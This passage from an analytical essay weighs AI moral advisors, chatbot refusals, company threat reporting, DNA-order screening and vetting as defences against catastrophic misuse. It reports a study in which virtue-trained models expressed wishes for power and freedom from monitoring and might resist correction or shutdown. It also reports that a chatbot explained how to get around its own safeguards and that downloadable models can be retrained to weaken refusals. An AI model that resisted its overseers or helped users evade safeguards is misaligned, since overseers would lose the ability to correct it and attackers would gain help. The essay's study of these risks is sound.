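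A shared advisor can reduce risk when one person's mistake is enough to cause a disaster. If 100 scientists know how to make a dangerous virus, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish the method, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will publish. If they all obeyed one advisor that had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the risk would be only 1 per cent. But sharing an advisor could also make it more likely that many people make the same mistake at once. And it would not stop a scientist who wanted to cause a pandemic and ignored the advice.

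Using several advisors would make widespread bad advice less likely. If a single advisor served everyone and had a 10 per cent chance of giving bad advice, the whole population would face that risk together. With ten such advisors, each serving a tenth of the population and making independent mistakes, the chance of at least half the population getting bad advice would fall to about 0.16 per cent. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because companies train their models on much of the same text and compete for good ratings. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy when they tested 11 models from seven developers, so the problem was not confined to one company.

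Published principles would also help, because outsiders could criticise them, notice when they change and test whether a model follows them. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish documents describing how their models should behave. But a company can publish good principles and fail to train its model to follow them. Reading the principles also wouldn't reveal a slight bias in which facts the model mentions, so somebody would have to test for it.

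Schaefer, in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, proposes limiting what moral enhancement tries to achieve. Direct enhancement aims to give people particular ideas, motives or behaviour. Indirect enhancement aims to make people better at reaching the right answer, without specifying that answer. Following John Stuart Mill, Schaefer argues that disagreement is valuable and that this counts against widespread direct enhancement. An advisor that taught people to check facts and consider objections would leave more room for disagreement than one that taught them utilitarianism.

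### Conflicting values and unwelcome advice

Liu and colleagues argue that Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor doesn't fit human psychology, because people don't have one stable set of principles for it to apply. They give different values priority in different situations, and a single event can change their minds. Someone who watched the video of George Floyd's murder might care much more about racial justice afterwards than when they set up the advisor. Values can also conflict, as when a user wants to favour minority-owned businesses but one of the advisor's built-in rules forbids racial discrimination. Liu and colleagues consider much of this flexibility useful, because it lets people respond to new situations.

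An advisor that kept learning about its user, like the proposed iSAGE, could avoid relying on outdated values. But Liu and colleagues warn that the likely result is "self-reinforcing cheerleading". People tend to accept advice that fits their existing views and reject the rest, so an advisor that learned from their reactions would offer more of what they already liked. It could therefore become sycophantic even if its makers never trained it on ratings.

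Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgement when it matched their political and moral intuitions. This is an obstacle, but the conspiracy experiments showed that people don't always resist an AI that contradicts their views.

People can often follow an argument that they would never have thought of, as students do when they read a proof. So another objection, that users can recognise good moral advice only if they already know what it looks like and therefore hardly need an advisor, is too strong. It works better against an advisor that gives only verdicts, since its users have no argument to check.

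Users might also treat advice as an excuse. Liu and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but they explain why the excuse would be a bad one. In an example they borrow from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he asks a priest whose opinions he already knows, he has partly chosen the answer by choosing the priest. He must then decide whether to follow the advice, so he remains responsible for what he does. The same is true of someone who tries several chatbots until one approves of his plan. Having many advisors with different values would protect society from shared mistakes, but it would also make it easier for users to find one that approves of what they already want to do.

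Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about an advisor for doctors, who already share four broad principles: respecting patients' choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being fair. But doctors could still reject advice they disliked or gradually lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

### Which failures could make a catastrophe more likely?

Someone who ignores an advisor is no more dangerous than before and usually just misses its benefit. Obeying without understanding is also fairly harmless while the advice is good, but it makes bad advice more dangerous because users who have stopped thinking for themselves are less likely to notice that the advice is bad.

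Control over values could raise the risk of catastrophe if it affected people with power. If officials in two rival nuclear states relied on advisors that exaggerated the danger of waiting, each side might become more willing to strike first. A ruler who controlled a popular advisor could also use it to persuade the public that a massacre was justified. Both outcomes could occur without the advisor influencing anyone in the apocalyptic residual.

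Sycophancy is the most worrying failure in the case of a lone attacker, because it could confirm his grievance. If someone like Marvin Heemeyer, the bulldozer attacker, asked a sycophantic chatbot whether his town had cheated him in a zoning dispute, it might agree and never mention how the dispute looked to his neighbours. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that he would become more certain he was right and less willing to make peace. They don't show that he would become violent, because refusing to apologise to a friend is very different from planning a murder.

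As with a drug, however, even a very rare effect would matter. The generous estimate based on the Reddit experiment is that an advisor would talk 480 potential attackers out of their plans. If the advisor had a billion users, turning one in two million of them into an attacker would cancel that benefit. No experiment of the usual size could detect such a small effect, so developers would have to reduce sycophancy without waiting for proof that it had made anyone dangerous.

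## Could an AI advisor stop an attacker without becoming surveillance?

A determined attacker doesn't have to ask an AI for moral advice, and if he does, he can ignore the answer or try another system. An AI system can also refuse to help him with the attack. This needs little surveillance, but it stops him only if he needs the help and can't get it elsewhere. To stop other attackers, the company that runs the system has to notice the danger and tell the police. It can't find the few dangerous users without checking what everybody writes.

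### Persuading, refusing and reporting

Suppose Paul, the imaginary virologist who wants as many people as possible to die, reveals his plan while asking a chatbot about an experiment. The chatbot could try to change his mind or refuse to help. It could also alert the company that runs it, which could then alert the police.

| Response | What the system must know | Whom it can reach | Cost in privacy |
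|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade the user | His reasons, and preferably something about his life | People willing to keep talking | Low for a single chat that nobody stores, high if the advisor follows him all day |
| Refuse to help | What he is asking for, and sometimes why | Anyone who needs this system's help | Low, unless the system has to work out who he is or what he intends |
| Alert the company | Which messages and accounts belong together | Anyone who reveals a plan on that company's system | Software checks everybody's conversations and employees read some of them |
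| Alert the police | Who and where he is, and how serious the threat is | People the police can find in time | Very high for those reported, including any who are harmless |

Persuasion seems the gentlest of these, but an advisor may need to know a lot about someone to persuade them. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI persuaded believers by answering each person's own reasons. Erler and Müller (2025) note in *AI as IA* that some philosophers want a moral advisor to monitor its user's body, mental state and surroundings constantly. If the police could obtain records of this monitoring, people who used an advisor to become more moral would be watched more closely than people who never tried. An advisor that knew this much and could also call the police would be quite close to Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

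One response can also undermine another. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this happened several times. Ending the chat prevents ChatGPT from helping with an attack, but ChatGPT also loses the chance to talk the user out of it, and the user may continue the conversation with a less careful system.

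### Refusing to help

An AI can refuse to help an attacker without convincing them that the attack is wrong, just as a pharmacist can refuse to sell poison without changing the customer's mind about murder. Refusal can therefore stop people who would never take a moral enhancement drug or listen to a moral argument, a group that includes most of the people this debate is about.

An AI advisor can stop attackers only at a step where they need its help. Paul already has a hazardous method, so a refusal might slow him down without stopping him. He could also hide his purpose by claiming to work on vaccines, or split the project into questions that each look harmless. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its model's safety performance can get worse as a conversation goes on, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

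Refusal could still matter more than advice. Suppose that 6,000 of the 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual couldn't carry out an attack without an AI's help, and that every system refused them. That would leave 2,000 attackers, and the risk in the log-uniform model would fall by about 15 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent in the generous estimate for an advisor that talked people out of their plans. If 2,000 of the 6,000 found a system that would help, the risk would fall by about 8 per cent. The 6,000 is invented, and the true number will change as AI improves and as other ways of learning the same skills appear.

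The most obvious place for an attacker to find a system that will help him is among the models anyone can download. If he runs one on his own computer, he can train it further to weaken its refusals, and no company can read his conversations or close his account. Refusals by commercial chatbots therefore help most while downloadable models are noticeably worse at the dangerous task.

A refusal intrudes less on privacy when it applies to everyone, because the company doesn't have to find out whom to restrict. Under OpenAI's October changes, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even where the detail is available elsewhere online. OpenAI wrote that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so they require no information about the person, but historians and journalists will get worse answers too. The company will also stop giving teenagers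 practical information about weapons. This spares other users the restriction, but requires OpenAI to estimate users' ages from signals such as their behaviour.

### Would a virtuous AI refuse more reliably?

Whether a model helps Paul depends partly on the character its developer has trained it to have. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, compared three kinds of character, each based on a written "constitution":

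- a **virtuous agent**, which values honesty, justice and temperance, and also its own autonomy and dignity
- a **subordinate agent**, which accepts the goals that humans set for it and obeys them (the model here is Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave")
- a **generic agent**, which is meant to be helpful and harmless without following any particular moral theory

The researchers began with questions that tend to draw harmful answers, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet. One AI model criticised the harmful answers and rewrote them to fit a constitution, and the researchers then trained another model on the results. They used Mistral-7B, a small downloadable model, for most of the experiments, but also trained two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

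One group of tests measured whether the models would help with things like weapons, cybercrime and harassment. Another checked for attitudes and behaviour that would threaten humanity's survival if a far more capable AI had them, such as wanting more power or freedom from human monitoring. The researchers examined both what the models said and what they did in simulated tasks.

All the trained models tended to become harder to misuse, especially the virtuous ones. But more virtue training also led models to show more of the attitudes that would be dangerous in a powerful AI. The subordinate models showed the fewest of these attitudes and were the most willing to help with harmful requests. This is roughly what we should expect. A model that relies on its own judgement can turn Paul away, but it may also resist its developers when they try to correct it or shut it down. A model that does what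 humans tell it will accept the correction, but because Paul is also human, it may help him too.

Del Pinal and colleagues think that making an AI subordinate "inevitably" makes it easier to misuse. That seems too strong, because a developer can decide separately whom a model should obey and in what matters. The model could let its overseers switch it off and still refuse every request for a biological weapon. The title is also more alarming than the evidence, since a small model that expresses a wish for power has very little ability to gain it. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to assume that an AI trained to be good will be safe in every other way. They also show how easily outsiders can change the character of a downloadable model.

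### How companies look for threats

Most of what companies do about dangerous users happens after the chatbot has answered or refused. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When the software flags an account, trained employees read the messages in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the warning, ban the user, or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

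The software also looks for patterns within a long conversation or across several, because a message that seems harmless alone may be worrying next to others. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). This should reduce both missed threats and false alarms, but it requires the system to connect things a person wrote at different times, as a human investigator would.

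OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has said that hundreds of millions of people use its models. If the figure were 800 million, OpenAI would have reported about one user in four million during those three months. It therefore rarely refers users to law enforcement, even though it routinely scans for cases to refer.

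The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company didn't say how many led to arrests, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether 200 is too many or too few.

Anthropic's privacy policy similarly allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*. When a government requests data, Anthropic requires a valid subpoena, warrant or other legal process, except in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. So a threat to property could be enough for Anthropic to volunteer data to the police, but not for the police to obtain it on request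 without legal process.

### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. Its software had flagged the account, and roughly a dozen employees had reviewed it. Some of them wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by the law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

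Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. The reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

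The ban didn't work either, as OpenAI discovered when the police released the shooter's name and it found a second account belonging to the same person. The company promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Making users prove who they are is more effective. Anthropic revised its privacy policy in 2026 to add biometric identity checks for consumer accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Such checks make it harder to open a second account, but they also remove the anonymity that makes some people willing to discuss embarrassing things.

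ChatGPT's refusals may have failed too. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist obtained some of the shooter's conversations and found that the chatbot had explained how to get around its own safeguards. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already apologised for not alerting them.

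OpenAI probably should have called the police in June 2025, but we don't know that a call would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find a reason to act, and their action would have had to make a difference more than seven months later.

The case is also evidence only about people who reveal themselves. The software did detect this user, who had discussed violence on a commercial chatbot under an account the company could later connect to a name. Someone planning to release a pathogen who had read about Tumbler Ridge would have good reason to be more careful.

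### Arrests after private conversations

A company that reports more people will also report more who would never have hurt anyone. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

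The report may have prevented a shooting, or she may have been venting in what she thought was private. The reviewers could not know which, and a threat together with a new gun is about as clear a warning as they are likely to get.

In Brazil, according to Rijo, the police arrested a farmer they accused of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in detention, then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a good deal, because a sycophantic chatbot might have encouraged him to go further than he would have gone alone.

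Mistakes would become far more common if companies tried to find the apocalyptic residual in this way. Suppose a billion people use one system, and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, wants to destroy civilisation. The software flags 90 per cent of these people and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, so human reviewers would examine 900 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. If the reviewers referred 90 per cent of the dangerous people and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the police would receive 810 correct reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones, or about 12 mistaken reports for every correct one.

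Some people would think this acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, especially if the police only asked a few questions. It would be much harder to justify if each of the 10,000 spent 54 days in detention. The assumption that the software would notice 90 per cent of the attackers is also very generous, because they would be trying to hide.

### Why people might stop confiding

People are less likely to tell an advisor about violent thoughts if they expect it to report them. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the resulting conflict between a duty to report threats and a duty to protect users' confidentiality. It is unclear how strongly the risk of being reported discourages people from confiding in a chatbot. The effect would be hard to measure because researchers would have to count what people decided not to write.

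Whether an advisor would prevent more attacks by reporting users depends on how many confide in it and how often persuasion or the police stop them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 users are each planning an attack. If the advisor never reported anyone, 300 would confide in it and it would persuade 10 per cent of those to stop, preventing 30 attacks. If it reported everyone who confided, perhaps only 100 would do so, but the police would stop 80 per cent of them, preventing 80 attacks. At these rates, reporting would prevent fewer attacks only if fewer than 38 users still confided.

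So the loss of confidence would have to be very large before reporting became useless against attackers. The better argument for confidentiality is that reporting could drive away people who would never attack anyone. Far more people have violent thoughts than act on them, and some are frightened by these thoughts and want help. If they stop talking to an advisor, they lose whatever good it might have done, and a few who would otherwise have remained harmless may become dangerous. The practitioners in Blasiak's workshops on extremism had a similar worry.

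Reporting also changes which attackers confide in the advisor. Those who still do will mostly be impulsive, desperate or unaware of the rules, and they may be planning a shooting. Someone who can engineer a virus probably knows that the advisor reports users, and is therefore less likely to confide in it. The 80 per cent figure is therefore much too high for the attackers who could do the most damage.

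Therapists have faced this conflict for decades. In 1969 a student in California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, and he later killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens. But a therapist hears only from patients who have come for treatment and decides about each one personally, whereas an AI company's software checks the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom have given no cause for concern.

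Stored conversations can also be used for other purposes. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the next six months it received 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. These numbers are small, and most of the requests may have been reasonable. But someone deciding whether to confide in an advisor has to consider everyone who might later read the conversation, including a future government with a different idea of what is dangerous.

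### Advisors that report less

One way to protect users' privacy is to run the advisor on their own devices. It could use detailed information about a user's moods, habits and relationships without sending any of it to a company. It could still argue with a user who was planning an attack, and refuse to help. Nobody else would learn what he had said, so the advisor would not be surveillance in any ordinary sense, but it could not warn anyone either.

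As a compromise, the device could check conversations itself and send an alert only if it found a serious threat. Apple proposed a similar system in 2021, in which iPhones would check photographs for known images of child abuse before uploading them. Critics warned that governments could make the system search for other things, and Apple later abandoned the plan. An advisor that looked for threats would have the same weakness, since a government could make it report political dissent too. It would also be easy to avoid, because Paul controls his own phone and could disable the checker or install a different model.

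Another option is to let users decide whom the system alerts. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) describes a voluntary "trusted contact" feature, which the company began offering to adults in May 2026. A user names a friend, relative or carer, and OpenAI may notify that person if its software and reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The feature doesn't cover threats to others. A similar one might help a person who feared his own temper, because he could choose someone who would calm him down. But it could go badly wrong if he chose the person he wanted to hurt, and Paul would simply not name anyone.

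Companies could also keep reporting but limit it to narrow triggers published in advance. People could then discuss anger, revenge fantasies or unpopular politics without wondering whether each remark might bring the police. For this to be credible, an independent auditor would have to check that the company followed its rule, and the company would have to publish how many people it reported and how many of those reports were mistaken. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

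A narrow trigger will miss some attackers, as OpenAI's did before Tumbler Ridge. The usual requirement that a threat be imminent makes sense for a shooting, which someone can carry out within hours of deciding to, but it is especially unsuitable for catastrophic misuse. Making a pathogen may take months or years, and the attack is not imminent for nearly all of that time, so a report that waits until it is may come too late.

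For weapons that could kill millions, a better trigger would depend on how much harm the person could do and how clearly he intended it, even if the attack was a year away. For example, a company might report somebody who repeatedly sought help with making a pathogen more contagious and also wrote that he wanted people to die. That rule would leave nearly all conversations private, but it would miss Paul if he kept his wishes to himself. If the company tried to catch him by dropping the requirement of stated intent, it would start reporting scientists like Maria, who ask many of the same questions because they want to make vaccines.

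## Would it be enough to screen or improve the few people able to cause a catastrophe?

Screening could reduce the risk for a few years, while a dangerous technology is still so hard to use that only a small group could cause a catastrophe with it. Bostrom otherwise expects little from changing people's motives, but he makes an exception for this early period. He imagines a technology that only biologists in one type of laboratory can use at first. Closer screening of job applicants at those laboratories could make a "meaningful dent" in the risk, and governments could use the time to introduce more lasting defences.

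Moral enhancement would also do more good in a small group. In the log-uniform model, halving the number of attackers removes about 30 per cent of the risk if there are ten, compared with about 8 per cent if there are 8,000.

All this assumes that somebody recognises the danger before the method spreads. Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments can identify the catastrophic ones before anyone develops them. He compares this to a good mechanic knowing which parts of a car are likely to fail. Such a map would show whose work needed vetting, but it might also show an attacker where to look. Bostrom warns that studying risks can itself produce dangerous information.

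### Vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens

The United States already vets a group of this kind. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. In 2024 it covered 230 organisations and 8,902 people with active security assessments, and it denied access to 18 people.

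The assessment is an FBI search of electronic records, according to the CDC, the public health agency that helps run the program. Applicants submit a form and fingerprints. The law excludes, among others, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. The FBI also looks for links to terrorist or violent organisations. Approval lasts up to three years.

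Employers must take extra precautions with staff who work with "Tier 1" agents, the ones that would be most dangerous if misused. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* says employers must assess these people before granting access, keep monitoring them afterwards, and give them a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own. It recommends looking at the "whole person" and suggests asking referees about the applicant's honesty, judgement and emotional stability. But most of the specific checks, including an interview, are optional.

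A records check can find a past crime but not a secret intention. The surgeon Ikuo Hayashi would probably have passed one before he joined Aum Shinrikyo. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Ivins was one of the people the government trusted most, a scientist at an army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

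People also change after they get the job. Ćirković points out that membership in the apocalyptic residual changes over time, so investigators should ask which experiences turn someone into a member. This is a good argument for the continuing checks on Tier 1 staff, since a colleague may notice a change that no database has recorded.

Bostrom points out that countries don't coordinate their rules, so an attacker could look for a country with weaker ones. He also notes that the rules concentrate on samples of dangerous organisms, while knowledge and equipment matter more and more. This second gap is still open. Between 2022 and 2025, federal agencies sold surplus, export-controlled laboratory equipment to apparent resellers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. The Government Accountability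 Office, which reported those sales, had earlier concluded that the Select Agent Program did not meet the key elements of effective oversight, according to The Scientist.

Some rules have become stricter. In January 2025 Nipah virus, which often kills the people it infects, became a Tier 1 agent, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024). A government can also keep the group small by refusing to fund research that would give more people the dangerous skills. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that makes pathogens more dangerous, such as by helping them spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Scientists must state in writing whether the ban covers their project, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

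However, the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it generally allows research done purely on computers. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

### Checking orders instead of people

Governments can also control the materials an attacker needs. Many biologists order synthetic DNA from companies, which can check who the customer is and whether the sequence comes from something dangerous. This involves much less monitoring than the Panopticon, because a company sees only its own customers and their orders.

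Until recently, American companies screened customers and orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the US government announced that scientists who use federal money to make or alter DNA must buy it from approved suppliers that do this screening, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"). They must also buy benchtop machines that make DNA from such suppliers. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said they would make misuse harder.

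The experts 王 quotes also see several weaknesses. The policy covers only federally funded scientists in the United States and only new machines, although many laboratories already own older ones. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the agency in charge will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

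According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress could extend the rules to everyone else, and draft legislation to do so already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans.

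In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time. If every attacker needed to buy DNA and tried only once, this would remove about 14 per cent of the risk in the log-uniform model. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would do much better, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers unsure which ones are.

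Order screening works best against outsiders. Paul, the malevolent virologist, has a real laboratory and a plausible reason to buy what he needs, so a supplier that checked his identity would find a qualified scientist. Stopping him would depend on the people who hired him and work with him.

### Why the size of the group matters

Suppose a test correctly identified 99 per cent of dangerous people and 99 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows what would happen if we gave it to everyone in the world, using Bostrom's guess that one person in a million is dangerous, or only to 10,000 laboratory workers.

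| Who takes the test | Dangerous people | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 8,000 | 7,920 | About 80 million | About 10,000 |
| 10,000 laboratory workers, one in 1,000 dangerous | 10 | About 10 | About 100 | About 10 |
| 10,000 laboratory workers, one in a million dangerous | 0.01 on average | 0.01 on average | About 100 | About 10,000 |

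If investigating each flagged person took one investigator two weeks, four investigators could check all the flagged laboratory workers in a year. Checking everyone flagged by screening the world's population would take more than three million investigators. A wrongly flagged laboratory worker might lose a job, which is serious, but screening everyone would put 80 million people under suspicion, more than the population of France.

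But the table also shows that screening a small group isn't enough to make the results trustworthy. If laboratory workers are no more dangerous than anyone else, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of the 10,000 is dangerous, and nearly everyone flagged will be innocent. The middle row gives the results if they are a thousand times more likely to be dangerous than other people. That multiple is probably too high, although someone who wanted a pathogen would have a reason to apply for a laboratory job.

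A second test of the same quality would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. Only about one harmless laboratory worker would then fail both, compared with about 800,000 harmless people if everyone in the world were tested. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, since a shy or eccentric person might do badly on both.

No known test of dangerousness is anywhere near 99 per cent accurate. If a more realistic test caught 70 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones, it would flag about 1,000 of the 10,000 workers and still miss three of the ten attackers, any one of whom could cause a catastrophe.

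Laboratories can get some protection without judging anyone's character by requiring two people to be present for the most dangerous work. If one worker in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance that a randomly chosen pair are both dangerous is about one in a million. The rule works less well if attackers can choose their partners or deceive a colleague about what they are doing.

Bostrom mentions a version of the Panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags. If a government made the list by testing the whole population with even the 99 per cent test, it would still tag about 80 million harmless people and miss 80 attackers.

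### Keeping malevolent people out of power

For Type-2a vulnerabilities, such as a safe first strike, a few leaders matter most. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that some of the worst catastrophes in history happened under leaders with highly malevolent personalities, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They define malevolence as high levels of Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They expect such leaders to take more risks, make more threats and be worse at compromise, all of which would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

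Their main proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat. Most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever person can lie. Former colleagues could describe the candidate instead, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day show whether someone feels distress when he sees another person in pain. This would take much more research, and scientists would have to train the method on people already known to be malevolent, who are mostly impulsive criminals who got caught. A patient, self-controlled person who has never broken the law may be more dangerous, and his brain may look different from theirs.

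Althaus and Baumann also recommend political measures, such as promoting democracy and reducing instability, because revolutions seem to help malevolent people rise to power. More cautiously, they suggest that if parents ever choose embryos for personality, the parents should avoid those with the highest genetic scores for malevolent traits. They do not advocate genetic enhancement, and they warn that a regime might use it to breed out rebelliousness.

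It isn't clear how much of the harm came from the leaders' personalities. Political instability and extremist ideology may explain more of it. Historians may also notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused disasters. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for many of the links "fairly weak", though they cite a study in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

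Governments could also use such a test against their opponents by falsely branding them psychopaths, as the Soviet Union did with other diagnoses. Even if used honestly, the test would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless people and 20 harmless candidates took it, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that it flagged at least one of them. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent, the chance would be about 88 per cent. A wrong result could change who governed a country, so voters should probably treat any result as one piece of evidence and not as a ban.

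EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* lists several later posts about defining and measuring malevolence, including one that gives reasons for optimism. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* says this may be one of the best problems to work on for the long-term future, but the career advice organisation knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

Screening would reduce the danger much less if only some countries did it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 10 per cent chance of having a malevolent leader. The chance that at least one state has such a leader would be about 61 per cent. If five states halved their chance through screening, the total would fall to 49 per cent, and if all nine did, it would fall to 37 per cent. Even if none of the nine leaders were malevolent, they could still start a war out of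 fear.

### Enhancement and advice for officials and scientists

Voluntary enhancement is more plausible for selected groups than for the public. An employer can make a treatment a condition of a particular job, and anyone who objects can work elsewhere. People in sensitive jobs already accept unusual intrusions. For example, those who handle American nuclear weapons belong to a reliability programme in which their superiors can suspend them from duty because of heavy drinking, a new medicine or a personal crisis.

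The main obstacle is that no drug reliably makes healthy people more moral. If one existed, a laboratory could watch for side effects and stop the programme if it went wrong, which would be much harder with billions of people. But some honest scientists would leave the field rather than take the drug, and losing many of them could slow work on vaccines.

AI advice is available now and would be easier to introduce. Under the new American policy, scientists must judge whether their own research is too dangerous, and they have an interest in deciding that it isn't. An AI advisor could question that judgement before the application reached a committee. This would help Maria, who wants to prevent harm but may be too ambitious to see a risk. It would do little about Paul, who would lie on the form and to the advisor. The institution should choose the advisor, because scientists might choose one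 that flattered them.

Flattery is an even greater danger for heads of government, who are often flattered already. A leader considering a first strike might benefit from an advisor that argued for waiting and pointed out that a warning could be false. But the leader could ignore the advisor, replace it or order its makers to change it. The advice would have more effect if it also went to other people who had to approve the attack.

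It is also much harder to impose conditions on leaders than on their employees. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force officer training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him. It checked the mental stability of its launch officers, but nobody had comparable authority to check the president's.

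Voters and parties could expect candidates to take a test before an election, as they sometimes expect them to publish their tax returns. Althaus and Baumann point out that candidates have a reason to show they are trustworthy, and that people already accept very intrusive checks for top-secret security clearances. If one candidate volunteered, the others might find it awkward to refuse. However, some voters like ruthless leaders and might favor a candidate because of a bad result.

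Nobody could make a dictator accept a test, a drug or an honest AI advisor, because he would control the people responsible for administering them. Other states could ask for these measures as part of a treaty, but they would have little reason to believe the reported results. Screening therefore has to happen before someone gains that much power, and the countries that most need it are the least likely to do it. Requiring several people to agree before a nuclear launch would be more reliable than trying to ensure that one person has good character, though a dictator could refuse that requirement too.

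### When the group stops being small

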